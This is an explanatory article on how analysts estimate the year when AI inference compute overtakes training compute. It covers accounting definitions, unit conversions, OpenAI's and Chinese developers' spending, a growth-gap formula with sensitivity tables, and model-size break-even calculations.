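# When inference overtakes training in total AI compute: how the date is estimated and what data would settle it

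## What counts as training compute and what counts as inference

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models use computing power, or compute, mainly for training, which is making models, and inference, which is running them. When someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a question, the computation that produces the answer is inference. Training and inference run on the same sort of specialised chips. Analysts have tried to estimate the crossover, the first year in which inference takes more of the world's AI compute than training does. Published dates range from 2024 to 2033.

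Estimates of the date differ partly because people disagree about how fast training and inference are growing, and partly because they count different things. Any estimate requires deciding where training ends, which unit to measure in, and whose computers to include, and the date means little unless readers know those decisions.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. To read or write one token, a chip combines it with the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs roughly 2P FLOP per token. Many recent models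 use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models P counts only these active parameters.

During training, a computer runs the model on existing text to predict each next token, which is called the forward pass. It then runs a backward pass to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and together they take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6PD FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act, apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and get 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Inference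 needs only the forward pass, but its total compute keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

When a company doesn't disclose P and D, analysts can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' rated peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the work achieves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. In one of the European Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Analysts also measure fleets of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, so a fleet of one million H100-equivalents has the same total rated speed as one million H100s.

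The largest training runs use more than a thousand times as much compute as these examples. The highest current estimate in Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such estimates come from a database maintained by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, and they are often rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

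### Work that fits neither label

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, clearly counts as training, and answering a paying customer is inference. Developers also use much of their compute for work that falls between the two.

Experiments are one example of computation that is hard to classify. Before a company commits to a large run, it trains many smaller models to see which ideas work, and it also trains some models that it never releases. The chips do the same work as in any other training run, but none of this computation goes directly into a product. Synthetic data is also hard to classify, because a finished model generates the text through inference, but the developer then uses the text to train another model.

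Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in a single run. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as pieces of code, a grader scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation can go into writing the attempts, which the model does one token at a time, much as it does in a chat with a customer.

Developers also run models for their own staff. An agent that writes research code runs on a finished model, so the computation is inference, but an accountant could reasonably book it as research. Some OpenAI researchers use $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, though the cost to OpenAI of producing them may be quite different. Staff outside research use the models too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*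 reports that over a quarter of what workers in business functions did with the company's coding tool, Codex, was engineering or coding.

The final training run is the run that produced a released model, excluding the experiments that preceded it. Development compute, which many sources call R&D compute, is all the computation a company uses to make models, including experiments, data generation and final runs. Inference compute is the computation used to run finished models, for customers or inside the company. Under these definitions, generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data both count as development, while running the in-house coding agent counts as inference.

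The AI Act imposes stricter duties on models above a threshold of training compute, so regulators have had to define what counts. For models above the threshold, the European Commission's guidelines count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out exploratory research, failed data experiments whose results the developer discards, safety tests and other evaluations. It also leaves out the training of reward models (the graders in reinforcement learning) and of any larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. For models below the threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Both measures of training compute are far smaller than development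 compute.

These exclusions make sense for a regulator judging how capable one model is, but they suit the crossover question badly, because a chip running a failed experiment is as unavailable to customers as one running a successful training job. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in this accounting could open loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds, and proposes seven principles for a common standard. No such standard governs published claims about the crossover, so readers have to check what each forecaster counts as training and as inference.

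### FLOP, chip-hours, electricity and dollars

Formulas for training and inference compute give results in FLOP, but companies mostly release figures in dollars or watts. Converting between these units can change the answer.

If a company rents all its chips at one price, its spending is proportional to its chip-hours but not necessarily to the FLOP it performs, because utilisation, the fraction of a chip's rated speed achieved, differs between kinds of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they assume less, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, because it involves a lot of inference, which they say uses chips less efficiently than training does. Suppose such a company rents equal numbers of chip-hours for training and inference,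 with 30% utilisation for training and 10% for inference. Inference then accounts for half of the spending but only a quarter of the FLOP. The inference share, meaning inference compute as a fraction of all the AI compute counted, is therefore 50% in dollars or chip-hours and 25% in FLOP.

If a developer serves customers at lower numerical precision than it trains, a count in FLOP will make inference look larger than a count in chip-hours would, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50% higher for a model trained in an 8-bit format than for one trained in the usual 16-bit format. The European Commission and the Epoch AI database both count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

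Electricity is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew nine- or tenfold in power terms, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the same fleet grew about 17-fold in H100-equivalents. A developer that trained on its newest chips and served customers from older ones would show a higher inference share in watts than in H100-equivalents.

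Even H100-equivalents are an imperfect guide to how much text a fleet can produce. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the rated compute of AI chips grew 2.6-fold over the year, while their capacity to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. Inference would therefore appear to grow much faster if measured by output than by rated chip compute.

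### One model, one developer or the world

For a single model, the comparison is between the compute used in one training run and the compute used for all the inference the model ever runs. Training compute is fixed once the run ends, but inference compute accumulates, so inference will overtake training for any model that stays popular long enough. We can't infer much about a developer's total compute from this, because the developer trains the next model while customers use the current one. Both quantities then keep growing, and inference can fall behind again after overtaking training.

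The count also depends on which computing is attributed to the developer. When a company publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, it does the training but other firms do much of the inference, so the developer's accounts show little inference however popular the model becomes. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies whose chips also serve other AI products and outside cloud customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell what share of those chips each laboratory uses.

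Worldwide totals avoid this problem but include a lot of computing that has little to do with the best-known models. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 added up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, including 1.7 million for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the worldwide stock at around 20 million. A worldwide inference share depends mainly on how the rest of that stock is used, which OpenAI's accounts don't cover.

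### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI is a good worked example because journalists saw financial documents that it had shown to investors in September 2024. It owned few chips that year and rented nearly all its compute from cloud companies, so its cloud bill covers almost all the compute it used. Epoch AI took the figures from reports in The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the expense was spread across several years' accounts. The amount spent on research compute was therefore larger, and Epoch estimated it at $2 billion by assuming a two-year schedule. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training from research, so Epoch added the two together, which gives about $5 billion of development compute.

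Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final training runs separately. It listed the models that OpenAI released or announced from roughly the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, reasoning that a model appears some months after its training. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $0.4 billion.

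For the other models, Epoch estimated training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. Its range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a little under $40 million, about a tenth of the figure for GPT-4.5. For the o-series, OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering, Epoch assumed extra training equal to 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. All the final runs together come to roughly $0.5 billion.

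OpenAI's inference in 2024 therefore cost nearly four times as much as its final training runs, but about 0.4 times as much as all its development. OpenAI had already passed the crossover in 2024 if "training" means only the final runs. If it means all development, inference spending would have had to grow almost threefold, while development spending stayed the same, to reach the crossover.

Inference spending stays below development compute spending under other plausible assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, development compute rises to $6 billion and the ratio of inference to development falls to 0.3. If it did not spread them at all, the ratio is 0.45. The $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this amount was significant but perhaps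 smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill. Even if the two were equal, inference would total $3.6 billion, compared with $5 billion for development. The documents also contain projections for the last quarter of 2024, but the totals are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its well-known losses.

Inference exceeded final training runs more clearly in dollars than in FLOP. Even at the top of all three of Epoch's ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than OpenAI spent on inference. But if the final runs achieved 35% utilisation and inference less than about 10%, the final runs performed more arithmetic than all of OpenAI's inference that year, and the crossover has not happened yet. Epoch's breakdown is in dollars, so it can't show which performed more arithmetic.

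### Final runs at other developers

The OpenAI estimate covers one company in one year, so it may not be typical. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on development compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of both companies' final training runs from the FLOP used to train their published models. They divided the FLOP by chip speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation and price. As with OpenAI, they matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

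| Developer | Period of spending | Development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only the computing services it bought from others, so any development work on its own hardware would make the true share smaller than 12.3%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, since experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. Denain and Wu expected companies behind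 the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a higher share on final runs, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. Three companies are too few to explain the differences, but each spent less than a quarter of the money on final runs.

These shares also determine how far apart the two possible crossovers are. At a company like OpenAI, inference compute passes that of final training runs when it reaches about a tenth of development compute. It must then grow roughly tenfold relative to development compute to pass the second crossover. With MiniMax's share, it must grow by a factor of between four and five. How many years this takes depends on how fast inference and development compute each grow.

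Compute for final training runs can even fall while total development compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that the saving applied only to GPT-5's final run, and that its total development compute was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who counted only final runs would have seen training compute fall despite this increase, and might have concluded that inference had overtaken training.

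*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) divides AI compute into training for models that developers release and everything else, which puts research experiments in the same category as inference. It assigns 40% of all AI compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. This split suited the paper's aim of predicting how many models would exceed regulatory thresholds, but the remaining 60% is not an inference share and does not show that inference has overtaken training. The 40% also looks high beside OpenAI's 2024 figures, where final training runs made up about 7% of spending on development and inference combined. One company's budget does not refute an estimate for the whole industry, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by that difference in scope alone.

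## How a crossover year is calculated

The simplest way to estimate a crossover year is to assume that training and inference compute each grow by a constant percentage every year, and then work out when they become equal. The calculation requires only how far inference is behind training today and how much faster it is growing. Small errors in either number can move the estimate by years.

### The formula

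Suppose training stands at T today and grows by a factor of a each year, so that a = 1.2 means 20% growth. Inference stands at I and grows by a factor of b. After t years, training has reached T × aᵗ and inference has reached I × bᵗ. The two are equal when (b/a)ᵗ = T/I. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

t = ln(T/I) ÷ (ln b − ln a)

The denominator, called the growth gap, is the logarithm of inference's yearly growth factor minus the logarithm of training's. If training is ahead and the growth gap is zero or negative, inference never catches up. If inference is already ahead and still growing faster, t is negative, meaning the crossover is in the past.

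The formula doesn't include the overall size of the industry, so a boom that doubles both training and inference doesn't change the crossover date.

### A worked example

A forecast by the financial data company S&P Global, *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026), contains all the numbers needed for the formula. It estimates what vendors earn from the hardware, software and rented chips that customers use for AI. In the forecast, revenue from inference rises from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, while revenue from training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job) rises from $127 billion to $336 billion.

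Over five years, inference revenue grows by a factor of 532/101, or 39.4% a year, while training revenue grows 21.5% a year. The logarithms of the two annual growth factors are 0.332 and 0.195, which differ by 0.138 before rounding. The logarithm of the starting ratio of training to inference revenue, 127/101, is 0.229. Dividing 0.229 by 0.138 puts the crossover about 1.7 years after 2025.

At these rates, inference is still behind training in 2026 ($141 billion against $154 billion) but ahead in 2027 ($196 billion against $187 billion). S&P also expects inference to overtake training in 2027, so the formula reproduces its arithmetic. This agreement isn't evidence that the forecast is right, because the growth rates come from the forecast itself.

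In October 2025, S&P Global's *AI infrastructure* (2025) put that year's total revenue at "more than $250 billion". By the following May, S&P had raised the figure to $337 billion, perhaps partly because it had widened its definition of the market. If the revision raised training and inference by the same proportion, it did not change the crossover date.

### The inference share follows an S-curve

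When training and inference compute both grow exponentially, the inference share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. It rises slowly at first, fastest as it passes 50%, and slowly again as it approaches 100%. The share at time t is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(t − t*))), where g is the growth gap and t* is the crossover date.

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used this curve to describe new technologies replacing old ones. The ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reports that this held with great precision across many historical cases, even where total production was irregular. Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a replacement by its "takeover time", the years the new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market.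 Synthetic rubber took 58 years by this measure, and the basic oxygen furnace, a faster way of making steel, took 10.5. With S&P's growth gap, inference would take about 32 years.

The comparison with rubber and steel is limited because inference can't replace training the way synthetic rubber can replace natural rubber. Without training, there would be no new models to run. The S-curve for AI compute comes from assuming that training and inference each grow at a constant rate, and Fisher and Pry's historical cases give no reason to think those rates will last.

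The straight line is still useful because it lets us calculate a growth gap from any two published shares. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects inference to make up 55% of spending on rented cloud infrastructure for AI in 2026 and 59% in 2027. The ratio of inference to training therefore rises from 1.22 to 1.44 in a year, and the growth gap is the natural logarithm of 1.44/1.22, or about 0.16. This is close to S&P's 0.138, although the market Gartner covers is much smaller, at about $42 billion in 2026.

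With S&P's growth gap, the inference share rises by at most about 3.4 percentage points a year. A five-point error in a survey's estimate of that share would therefore shift the estimated crossover by about a year and a half.

### Yearly use and cumulative use

The formula finds the first year in which inference uses more compute than training. An analyst could also add up the compute used for each since some starting date and find when the inference total becomes larger. That date comes later, because inference first has to make up the lead that training built in earlier years.

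If we assume constant growth rates in S&P's series, cumulative spending from 2025 to the end of 2027 is $438 billion on inference and $469 billion on training. By the end of 2028 the totals are $712 billion and $696 billion, so cumulative inference spending overtakes training spending that year. If we extend both trends backwards to include all spending before 2025, the crossover comes in 2031. A claim about cumulative compute therefore needs a stated starting date.

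The difference affects how we read S&P's 2027 date. Most of the revenue in its forecast comes from hardware, and a chip sold in 2026 may still be running in 2029. Yearly revenue measures new purchases, while the chips in operation were bought over several years. If chips stayed in the use they were bought for, inference would overtake training later in the working fleet than in sales.

### Changing the growth rates

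The table keeps S&P's starting ratio and its 21.5% growth in training, and changes only the growth of inference.

| Yearly growth of inference | Growth gap | Wait from 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.211 | 1.1 years | 2026.1 |
| 39.4% (S&P Global) | 0.138 | 1.7 years | 2026.7 |
| 35% | 0.106 | 2.2 years | 2027.2 |
| 30% | 0.068 | 3.4 years | 2028.4 |
| 25% | 0.029 | 8.0 years | 2033.0 |
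| 22% | 0.004 | 54 years | 2079 |
| 21% | below zero | none | never |

Slower inference growth moves the crossover date much more than faster growth does. If inference grows about 14 percentage points faster than S&P expects, the crossover comes eight months earlier, but if it grows 14 points slower, the crossover comes more than six years later. The formula divides by the gap between the two growth rates, so the wait becomes very long as the gap approaches zero. When the gap is small, even rounding can change the year. With inference growing 25% a year, rounding training's growth to 21% gives 2032, while rounding it to 22% gives 2034.

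We therefore learn little about the date from a high growth rate for inference unless we also know how fast training is growing. The consultancy ABI Research expects the power capacity used for inference to rise from 2 gigawatts in 2026 to 46 in 2035, or about 42% a year. That is slightly faster than S&P's forecast for revenue, yet ABI puts the crossover six years later, in 2033. ABI also expects training to keep growing strongly and to pass 35 gigawatts by 2035.

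### Changing the starting ratio

An error in the starting ratio has a more even effect, since doubling the ratio moves the date by as many years as halving it. If the true ratio of training to inference in 2025 was twice S&P's figure, the crossover comes ln 2 ÷ 0.138, or about five years, later, in late 2031. If the true ratio was half S&P's figure, inference was already ahead in 2025. The same error moves the date further when the growth gap is smaller. With inference growing 30% a year, a factor of two moves it by ten years.

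Errors of this size are plausible. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, a 2025 paper on measuring training energy, collects older estimates of inference's share of machine learning's energy use, which range from 35% to 60%.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* notes that these estimates predate the wide use of chatbots. Still, the two ends of the range imply ratios of training to inference that differ by a factor of 2.8. At S&P's growth gap, that difference shifts the crossover year by more than seven years.

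S&P's own figures for 2025 also differ from one another. In an S&P Global survey that year, organisations reported using 32% of their AI infrastructure for training and fine-tuning and 30% for inference. Starting from that ratio instead of the revenue ratio shortens the estimated time to crossover from 1.7 years to about six months.

In the same survey, 35% of use fell under data ingestion and preparation. S&P's revenue forecast has a similar category, worth $109 billion in 2025 and $295 billion in 2030, but S&P leaves it out when comparing inference with training. Counting it as part of making models raises the starting ratio to 236/101 and moves the crossover from 2027 to 2031. Some data preparation presumably serves inference, so adding all of it to training overstates training's share, but the choice of category affects the crossover date more than most plausible measurement errors would.

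Converting from dollars to FLOP can change the date even more. If utilisation is 30% for training and 10% for inference, the starting ratio of training to inference triples. That would add eight years to the same forecast, putting the crossover in FLOP around 2034 or 2035.

### Why the range of dates has a long late tail

A simple simulation shows how uncertainty about growth affects the crossover date. It keeps S&P's starting ratio fixed and draws the logarithm of each growth factor at random from its own normal distribution, centred on S&P's value with a standard deviation of 0.07. About two-thirds of the inference draws then fall between 30% and 50% growth a year, and about two-thirds of the training draws fall between 13% and 30%. Each pair of draws gives one crossover date.

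The width of the curves is a judgement. Central forecasts for inference are closer together than the curves' width suggests. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that demand for data centre capacity will grow 35% a year, and Futurum Group (2026), a technology research firm, forecasts that revenue will grow 36%. But forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, and S&P raised its forecast of total revenue through 2030 by 25% between editions.

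The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, so we can calculate exactly what a very long run of draws would give.

| Year | Draws in which inference has caught up |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 18% |
| 2027 | 59% |
| 2028 | 73% |
| 2030 | 82% |
| 2035 | 88% |
| 2050 | 90% |
| Never | 8% never catch up |

The median date is 2026.7, the same as in the worked example. The earliest tenth of the dates come less than a year before the median, while the latest tenth come after 2046 or never. The average date is useless, even if we leave out the draws in which inference never catches up. A few draws have a growth gap barely above zero and give dates thousands of years away, so the average keeps changing sharply however many draws we make. A forecaster should report the median and the chance of a crossover by particular years.

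Uncertainty about the starting ratio mostly spreads out the early part of the range of crossover years. If we also draw the ratio at random, with 95% of values within a factor of two of S&P's figure, inference is already ahead of training in 2025 in 26% of draws. That share rises to 78% by 2030 and 86% by 2035.

The simulation also assumes that surprises in training and inference are unrelated. If a boom tends to raise both (a correlation of 0.5), the growth gap varies less and the chance of "never" falls from 8% to about 2%. If one use tends to grow at the other's expense (a correlation of −0.5), the chance rises to 13%.

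### Both uses share one fleet of chips

The formula has training and inference grow independently, but both need chips from the same limited supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies can serve only as much demand as their chips allow, so an analyst who uses demand growth in the formula will get a crossover year that is too early.

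Another method is to forecast total compute first and then divide it between training and inference. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between countries, multiplies each country's total compute by the fraction it allocates to training and treats the rest as inference. Inference then overtakes training when it reaches half the total, so the crossover depends on whether inference grows faster than total compute.

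Training and inference revenue in S&P's forecast together grow from $228 billion to $868 billion, or 30.7% a year. The table above lowers inference growth to 30% without changing training, which implies that nobody buys the chips inference no longer needs. If companies instead buy those chips and use them for training, the total still grows 30.7% a year, so inference grows more slowly than the total and never overtakes training, whereas the table gives a crossover at 2028.4. With inference growing 35% a year, the crossover moves from 2027.2 to 2028.7.

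### Growth rates change

Growth in AI spending will probably slow. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects spending on AI infrastructure to grow about 56% in 2026, but its forecasts of $1.08 trillion for 2029 and $1.21 trillion for 2030 imply growth of 12% in 2030. A slowdown delays the crossover only if it narrows the gap between the growth rates of inference and training compute, as it would if both rates fell by the same proportion.

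The growth gap can narrow substantially over time. Futurum estimates that from 2022 to 2025, revenue from inference grew from $1.2 billion to $23.1 billion and revenue from training from $3.4 billion to $16.3 billion, a growth gap of 0.46. For 2025 to 2030, it forecasts a gap of only 0.12. Working backwards from the 2025 revenues with the later gap would suggest that the two were equal in 2022, when training revenue was nearly three times as large by Futurum's estimates.

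If the growth gap between inference and training narrows over time, a crossover that is already near is delayed only slightly, but a distant one may never happen. If S&P's growth gap shrinks by a fifth each year, the crossover takes 1.8 years instead of 1.7. But if the true starting ratio is twice S&P's, the crossover takes 6.7 years with a constant gap and never happens with the shrinking one, because the yearly gains don't add up to enough to close the distance.

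The gap between the growth rates of inference and training could also widen. Deloitte thinks that growth in demand for training compute has probably slowed since 2023 and 2024. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) expects inference growth to accelerate sharply from 2030, so a formula using ABI's growth rates from the late 2020s would put the crossover too late.

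Growth rates also depend on the unit. On Li's figures, measuring inference by capacity to run agents and training by rated chip compute would add 0.57 to the growth gap, four times S&P's entire gap, even if no chips moved between training and inference.

### Companies can move chips between uses

Training and inference commonly run on the same kinds of chips, a practice that *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues against. A developer can therefore move chips to inference when a product becomes popular and back for a large training run, so the starting ratio may depend on which months an analyst measures.

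Developers may also have a reason to keep training and inference compute roughly equal. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer gets a given level of performance most cheaply when it spends comparable amounts on each. If so, the growth gap would shrink as inference approached half of the total, and inference's share could rise above and fall below half repeatedly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) derives its estimate of inference growth, about 2.3-fold a year, by assuming that the ratio of inference to training compute stays fixed. Under that assumption the growth gap is zero, so the formula gives no crossover date.

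## How assumptions about model size change the result

The formula for the crossover year needs starting amounts of training and inference compute, and companies rarely publish either. Analysts often calculate them from the size of a model, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount it processes for users. A larger model takes more compute both to train and to run, so assuming a larger model can make the estimated crossover earlier, later or no different, depending on what else the analyst holds fixed.

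### When a model's inference overtakes its training

Suppose a developer trains a model with P active parameters on D tokens, and the model then processes T tokens for users, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Training takes about 6PD FLOP and inference about 2PT. (Many papers write N for the number of active parameters, and so speak of 6ND and 2N.) Inference is larger once 2PT exceeds 6PD, and dividing both sides by 2P gives

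T > 3D

A model's lifetime inference compute therefore overtakes its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that happens at about 45 trillion.

Some older evidence suggests that parameter counts are a good guide to inference compute. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compared image-recognition networks. The correlation between parameters and inference FLOP was 0.994 among transformers, the design that language models also use, and 0.772 among older convolutional networks.

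The 3D rule compares inference with only the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly a tenth of its development compute budget on final runs. If "training" means all development, a model whose final run used that share of its development compute would have to process about 30D tokens for inference to match training.

### What the analyst holds fixed

P cancelled out of the calculation above because D stayed the same. Other assumptions give different results.

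| Held fixed | Tokens needed to break even | Effect of making the model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (D) | 3D | None |
| Training tokens per parameter (D/P) | 3 × (D/P) × P | Ten times as many tokens |
| Training compute (C) | C ÷ 2P | A tenth as many tokens |

Model size alone is a poor guide to the break-even point. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. The three are almost the same size, but their break-even points are 3, 6 and 45 trillion tokens.

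In the second row, the developer uses more data for larger models. Under a 2022 rule named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, parameters and training tokens should grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 1.4 trillion training tokens and breaks even at 4.2 trillion inference tokens. One with 700 billion parameters needs 14 trillion and breaks even at 42 trillion. The larger model takes 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much per token of inference, so it must process ten times as many tokens to break even.

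With a fixed training compute budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens and uses more compute per token at inference, so inference compute overtakes training compute sooner. An analyst who estimates training compute from chip counts and then guesses the model's size will therefore get an earlier date from a larger guess.

Changes in model size affect growth rates in the same way. If we know the growth of training compute independently, doubling active parameters every year adds 0.69 to the growth gap, five times the gap in S&P's forecast. If we calculate training compute as 6PD, growth in P raises training and inference compute by the same factor, so the gap doesn't change.

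All of this assumes that the number of tokens users want doesn't depend on the model's size. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) makes that assumption for models of equal quality, but notes that smaller ones may attract more use because they respond faster. The assumption fails completely when a company's chips are already all in use, because a larger model then produces fewer tokens from the same chips and inference compute doesn't change.

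### GPT-6 Astra

Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so C is fixed at that value. OpenAI hasn't published the model's parameter count, P, so the table shows results for several values. For each one, C/(6P) is the implied number of training tokens, and C/(2P) is the break-even point, the number of inference tokens at which inference has used as much compute as training.

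| Assumed active parameters | Implied training tokens | Tokens needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1,570 trillion | 4,700 trillion (4.7 × 10¹⁵) |
| 1 trillion | 157 trillion | 470 trillion (4.7 × 10¹⁴) |
| 2.8 trillion | 56 trillion | 168 trillion |
| 15.7 trillion | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |

The first two sizes are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of the real model. The third is the size at which the budget buys 20 training tokens per parameter. The fourth comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required in Europe. It puts the text in the training data at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three brackets on the form. If the run used at least that many, the model can have at most about 16 trillion active parameters, which is a very loose limit. At the other end, 100 billion looks too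 small because it implies about a hundred times as many training tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.

The break-even point differs by a factor of more than 150 between the first and last rows of the table. At 1.2 billion tokens a second, the rate Epoch AI reports for Google across all its platforms, a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach its break-even point in 45 days, and one with one trillion would reach it in four and a half days. The training estimate is also uncertain, and if the true figure is three times as high, every break-even point in the table triples.

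It is also unclear when to stop counting a model's inference tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. If the newer version reuses the same pre-training, its tokens should arguably count towards the same break-even point. If OpenAI trained the newer version from scratch, GPT-6 Astra may have had only a few months of heavy use to reach that point.

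There is little other public evidence of the model's size. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, states in its profile *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI has not disclosed a parameter count. In August the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, which repeated a social media leak that put the model at about 10 trillion parameters. Nobody has confirmed the leak, and the figure appears to be the total parameter count rather than the active count. If a tenth of those parameters were active, the second row of the table would apply, and the break-even point would be 470 trillion tokens. Using the full 10 trillion by mistake would give 47 trillion tokens.

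Prices also give some evidence of model size. Epoch AI infers that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a published size of one trillion parameters, is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, 12.5 times Kimi's price. But Epoch had to guess both companies' profit margins to get even a rough comparison, and a model can be expensive for reasons other than its size.

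### Long contexts

The 2P rule counts only arithmetic that involves the model's parameters. A language model also compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context, the text it is working on. This step, called attention, takes more arithmetic as the context gets longer. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, therefore adds a second term, so that inference takes about

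2P + 4LHQS

Running a model takes about 2N + 4LHQS FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the number of values each head works with, and S the context length. In training, both terms are three times as large. The 3D rule, that inference overtakes training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, therefore still holds if contexts are equally long in training and in use.

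Estimates based only on a model's parameter count leave out the compute used by attention, which is often significant. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters and a training context of 8,192 tokens. Training takes 57.9 billion FLOP per token, of which attention accounts for 12.9 billion, or 22%. If users then gave this model contexts of 128,000 tokens, inference would take about 82 billion FLOP per token, compared with 15 billion for the parameters alone. Inference would overtake training after 0.7 times as many tokens as the model was trained on, instead of the 3 times estimated from parameters alone.

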